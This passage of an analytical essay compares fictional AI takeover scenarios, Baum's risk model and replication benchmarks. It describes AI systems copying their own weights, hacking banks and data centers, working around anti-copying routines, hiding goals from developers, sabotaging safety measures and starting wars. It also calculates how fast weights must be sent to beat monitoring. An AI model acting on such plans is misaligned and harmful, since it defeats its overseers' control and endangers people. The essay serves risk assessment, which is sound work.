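The LessWrong readers judged only Campos's story. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, asked more generally whether LLMs had the abilities a takeover might need. He took six abilities from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work and added dangerous goals as a seventh characteristic, and all seven appear in Campos's story.

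| Characteristic | In Campos's story | Baum on the LLMs of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | The copies improve their own code (Phase 5) | Only in narrow areas |
| Strategizing | The model gets around its limits and exploits rival states (Phases 3 and 5) | Poor even at basic tasks |
| Social manipulation | It threatens people and makes deals with governments (Phases 3 and 5) | Some ability to deceive |
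| Hacking | It breaks into banks and a data center (Phase 3) | A tool for human hackers |
| Technology research | It designs robots (Phase 5) | A tool for human researchers |
| Economic productivity | It runs AI Test (Phases 2 and 5) | Promising but unreliable |
| Dangerous goals | It puts AI Test's money above human lives (Phase 5) | Unclear |

Baum combined them in a simple model:

$$R = P_T(C_1, \dots, C_6) \times P_K(C_7)$$

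$R$ is the risk of a takeover catastrophe. $P_T$ is the probability that an AI system can take over, which depends on the six abilities $C_1$ to $C_6$. $P_K$ is the probability that a catastrophe follows if it can, which depends on its goals, $C_7$. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, a system that can't take over poses little risk, however bad its goals are. Baum didn't put numbers in the formula but judged $P_T$ to be low, perhaps very low, for the models of the time, which did "not come close" to having the necessary abilities.

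His main reason was that LLMs were bad at planning. He cited a test in which GPT-4 had to write sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, such as "Alice likes Bob". It failed even with a hint about the structure. This reason mostly no longer applies. The best models now run a simulated business for a year, negotiating with difficult suppliers, with no decline in performance, although they still earn much less than a skilled person could.

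Baum also wrote that LLMs helped human hackers but did not carry out attacks in pursuit of their own goals. The Medicare breach weakens this distinction between a tool and an attacker, even if nobody can tell from the breach what goal the agent was pursuing. Baum was similarly cautious about models that wrote about acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, since they might only be repeating patterns from their training text. That explanation fits ROME less well, because it used the chips rather than just writing about acquiring resources.

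Other parts of his case have held up better. An AI that loses money on all of its businesses is far from able to run an economy without people, and none of these incidents involved an AI inventing technology to overpower humans. Baum did not rule out a takeover by future LLMs. He recommended watching for improvements in the abilities on his list and taking stronger measures if they appeared, possibly including a halt to development. Planning and hacking have both improved enough to count as warning signs by that standard.

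One sceptical argument from 2025 is that LLM agents pose little danger of a takeover even if they become reliable. On this view, they will level off at about the ability of a smart human, so they won't invent the science needed for a sudden takeover, and they can't easily improve themselves, because a better base model needs a new training run that takes weeks or months on a great deal of hardware. This is a good objection to Phase 5, in which the copies become much smarter within a week.

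The idea that LLMs have a human-level ceiling is less convincing. One reply at the time pointed out that LLMs' abilities are uneven: they could already win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but handled long texts worse than people do. The model in Campos's scenario is similarly uneven, far better at hacking than at honest business.

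## Copying itself and exploiting rival states, compared with other takeover stories

Campos drew two lessons from writing *AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs*. The first is that, as long as AI is at roughly human level, almost any takeover requires a model to copy its weights to other data centers. He argued that keeping the weights safe from the model itself could therefore be "extremely promising", if anyone can make it work. The second is that copies of a model can gain power by exploiting rivalry between states, such as China and the United States.

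Campos doesn't explain why copying matters so much, but his plot shows why. Magma's board gets the parent's power cut within a couple of hours, and from then on the AI depends entirely on copies that Magma doesn't control.

### Moving a terabyte

The story gives no size for the model. As an illustration, suppose it is as large as PaLM, with 540 billion weights, and that each weight takes up 2 bytes. The file is then about 1.08 terabytes. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, sending it takes

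$$\frac{540 \times 10^9 \times 2 \times 8 \text{ bits}}{10^9 \text{ bits per second}} = 8{,}640 \text{ seconds} = 2.4 \text{ hours}$$

Copying the AI takes 10 days at 10 megabits per second. The original AI loses power about 22 hours after "the first hack", so it needs to average at least 109 megabits per second to finish one copy before then. A cap well below that speed would probably have left the first copy unfinished when the developers noticed the anomaly. Magma could have set such a cap without much disruption, since an AI that runs a small online company has little reason to send out a terabyte in a day. The limit in the story applies to the number of web requests rather than the amount of data.

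A bandwidth cap works best against a model that has little time to copy itself, like the one in Campos's scenario. With ten days unmonitored, a model could copy itself even over the slow connection. Hardware is less of an obstacle, because 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold the weights, though running the model would take somewhat more memory.

The only comment on the cross-posted copy of the story disputed the first lesson. The commenter suggested that an agent might not need to copy any weights, because it could run on a server and send its questions to various companies' language models. Such an agent would be small and easy to move, but it would depend on those companies' services for all its thinking, and they could block it. The objection therefore works for an agent that nobody is looking for yet, but once people start looking, the agent needs a model that nobody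 can switch off.

Published weights are a bigger problem for Campos's strategy. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Anyone, including another AI, can download an open model, so even a company that guards its own weights perfectly only delays when a similar model becomes available to everyone.

### Tests of autonomous replication

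AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the weights, getting copies to run on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping the copies running beyond human control. It tests these with 20 families of tasks, using simulated versions of outside services where possible. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and above 50% on the hardest versions of 9 families.

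That was further from a break-out than it sounds. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would score above 50%. In a real break-out, the failed attempts might alert someone. The models were good at using cloud providers' websites, but they failed every identity check and struggled with more realistic protections for the weights. This is mildly good news for Campos's first lesson, at least for the models of early 2025.

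On 11 of the task families, the best model of early 2023, when Campos published his story, succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still weakest at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI cautioned that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to.

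Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the whole sequence from break-in to working copy in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model small enough to run on a single high-end chip, also reached 33%. In one three-step demonstration, each copy broke into the next machine and made another copy.

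The researchers told the models to replicate and gave them deliberately vulnerable targets. The closed models copied Qwen's weights instead of their own, so Opus 4.6 left behind a weaker model than itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 could have stolen its own weights from Anthropic, the step Campos wanted to block. Experts cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. But the 119-gigabyte file in Palisade's test would take only 16 minutes to transfer at 1 gigabit per second, so the monitoring would have to detect it quickly.

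The newest experiments test whether a model needs a data center to copy itself. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied small models on cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), GLM-5.2, a larger open model, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test from which the Anthropic researchers had removed some security steps. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will reach that level by the end of 2026.

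Cutting the power at one site wouldn't stop such a replicator. But it would spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days, and it would be much less capable than the largest models. Campos's model needs a data center because it is large, and most of the plot depends on abilities that a small model doesn't have.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. The rating is based on two 2025 studies, including RepliBench, neither of which showed a model replicating for long against realistic obstacles. The results from 2026 make the first copy in Campos's story fairly believable if nobody protects the weights. They provide less evidence about whether copies could survive for weeks while governments hunt for them. The nearest real case may be the hack of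 Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI's agents coordinated the hack over several days in July 2026.

### Four other takeover stories

Nobody can test the second lesson in a laboratory. Other takeover stories show whether an AI could plausibly win without exploiting rival states, though they can't show how likely a takeover is.

In Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a researcher starts a routine experiment. Overnight, the AI works out that its reward is a piece of software. It reads about Clippy, a fictional AI that takes over the world, and considers that it might be Clippy itself. This seems very unlikely, but the imagined reward is so large that the AI begins to act like Clippy, which makes it more confident that it is. Campos raised a similar idea in January 2023. The AI copies 50 terabytes to another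 machine unnoticed, steals cryptocurrency and spreads to about a billion devices. A government AI raises the alarm, but its managers stop to check the result, and Clippy destroys it with hijacked drones. Within about a month, Clippy has won and launches the remaining nuclear missiles.

von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues (2023), in *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)*, began with a small group of open-source developers. Their agent rewrites its own program to get higher scores on a set of benchmarks. They include a routine that prevents it from copying itself, but the agent treats the routine as a bug and works around it. People then delete the copies that are easiest to find, so the elusive ones survive and multiply, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. The copies fight over computers until online services and supply chains collapse. One agent offers to restore order, and desperate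 people accept. The story ends with that agent in control of most technical infrastructure, and its authors believed that humanity would eventually die out.

One reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, liked the story but expected the best AI to stay in the big companies, and thought the open models of the time were too weak to start such a process. Karl von Wendt agreed that it wasn't the most likely scenario. Kokotajlo's point about open models is somewhat weaker now that a small one can copy itself in a third of attempts, though only onto easy targets.

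The AI in Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) is more patient. U3, a superintelligent model, secretly takes control of its developer's computers, sabotages the safety measures and spreads around the world, including to rival countries. It uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers, then releases engineered pathogens. Its hidden industrial bases and human helpers let it outpace what remains of the governments, and it keeps the few survivors in confinement.

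Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and four co-authors published AI 2027 in April 2025. In their scenario, a leading American company automates its own AI research, and China steals the weights of one of the company's models. A later model, Agent-4, develops its own goals and secretly undermines the work meant to keep its successor under control. When the company finds evidence of this, the story splits into two endings. In one, the company carries on because China is close behind. American and Chinese leaders give their AIs more and more power, the AIs make a deal with each other, and in 2030 they kill humanity. In the other, the company slows down and builds safer models, and people survive.

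Kokotajlo has since changed the dates more than the plot. When AI 2027 came out, his median forecast for superintelligence was 2027. By September 2025 it was 2029, he told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview. It moved because he and his colleagues had improved their forecasting model, and because he had learned of an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. He called AI 2027's happier ending, in which one company pauses at the last minute, a "terrifying path" and didn't recommend copying it.

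| | Campos | Branwen | von Wendt and colleagues | Clymer | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | Training for profit | Training on many tasks, plus a story about Clippy | Instruction to raise benchmark scores | Training at an AI company | Training at an AI company |
| Misbehaviour | Soon discovered | Hidden for days, then open | Soon discovered | Hidden | Hidden, then partly discovered |
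| Do copies leave the developer? | Yes, by hacking | Yes, by hacking | Yes, onto outside servers | Yes, secretly | China steals one model; the company deploys others |
| Part played by states | China and Iran make deals with the AI | They react too slowly and quarrel | They react too slowly | The AI tricks them into a war | Their race gives the AIs power |
| Time to takeover | A few weeks or more after the break-out | About a month | Not stated | About two years | About five years, from 2025 to 2030 |
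| Fate of humans | The AI kills them | The AI apparently kills them | Left open, probably extinction | A few survive in confinement | Extinction or survival, depending on the ending |

### How much rivalry matters

In two of the five stories, the AI wins without exploiting rivalry between states, mainly because governments are slow, so such rivalry is useful to an AI but not obviously necessary. It matters most in the stories where people have enough time to organize a response.

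Campos's version is hard to accept because China and Iran knowingly make a deal with an AI that has just attacked American banks. The copies run on servers inside those countries, so the governments could seize the machines and study the weights instead of bargaining. They might even be able to get the weights without the AI's help. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security staff at AI companies assume China has probably penetrated their systems already and could take what it "really wanted". The first lesson therefore has a gap, since a company could keep its weights safe from the model and still lose them to a rival state.

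The governments in AI 2027 behave more believably. Each gives its own AI more power for fear of falling behind, and neither has to trust an intruder. Clymer's governments don't have to cooperate with the AI either, but his plot works only if the fabricated intelligence fools several of them at once.

A smaller part of Campos's second lesson, that the United States can't shut down a server in China without China's help, is much more convincing. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a 2026 essay about runaway open-source agents, describes the same difficulty. Even if people trace an agent to a particular machine, they may need a hostile country's help to switch it off, and by then the agent may have backed itself up somewhere else.

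Kokotajlo's proposal for agreements between the United States and China would help here. He wants devices that let each country check what the other's AI chips are doing, because he doesn't expect the two to trust each other. He thinks it is relatively easy to find out where chips are and whether they are on, and harder to tell what they are computing. In Campos's scenario, the easier check would let China prove that it had switched off a particular data center, but it wouldn't help if China wanted to keep the AI running.

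### Early theft or patient deception

Campos's model breaks out early to make money, and its developers notice within a day. The AIs in the two 2025 stories hide what they are doing from their developers. These stories assume that companies will hand much of their own research to AI, which gives the AI a good reason to wait.

An early break-out is easier to believe in one respect, because it requires less of the AI. Campos's model only has to find that theft benefits it. It doesn't need to keep up an act for years or hide a plan from everyone who examines it. In Branwen's story, Clippy doesn't know whether anyone has noticed its escape. If someone has, waiting could mean losing its only copy, so it decides to move fast. The same reason for haste would suit Campos's model, which has left an obvious trail and is in even more danger if it waits.

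The later parts of the scenario are harder to make plausible. Magma and the US government know about the break-out in its first days, so Campos has to make all their efforts to stop the AI fail while it is still only somewhat better than people. He also leaves very little time for developing robots. Kokotajlo expects even a superintelligence to need months to create a robot economy, at first by converting car factories and paying people to work in them. Campos's AI is already designing its robots two weeks after the accident.

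An AI that patiently deceives people can avoid a human response, since people don't fight an AI they trust. However, it has to keep its real goals through further training, and none of its many copies can give it away. This kind of story is also hard to test, because a model waiting for its chance and a model with good intentions can behave identically. AI 2027 is easier to test against evidence than most stories of this type because Agent-4 makes mistakes and people catch it. The bad ending then depends on leaders seeing the warning and continuing because they are afraid of China.

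The 2025 stories also show that Campos overstated his first lesson. In AI 2027, the company and the government give the AI all the computers it needs, so a perfect barrier around the weights would not prevent the takeover. Campos limited his claim to human-level AI, and the AIs that take over in the 2025 stories are far beyond that. But Cotra's Alex gets its opportunity in much the same way, when Magma itself puts a huge number of copies to work. Securing the weights would help much less against a model that its developer is eager to deploy everywhere than against one that has to escape.
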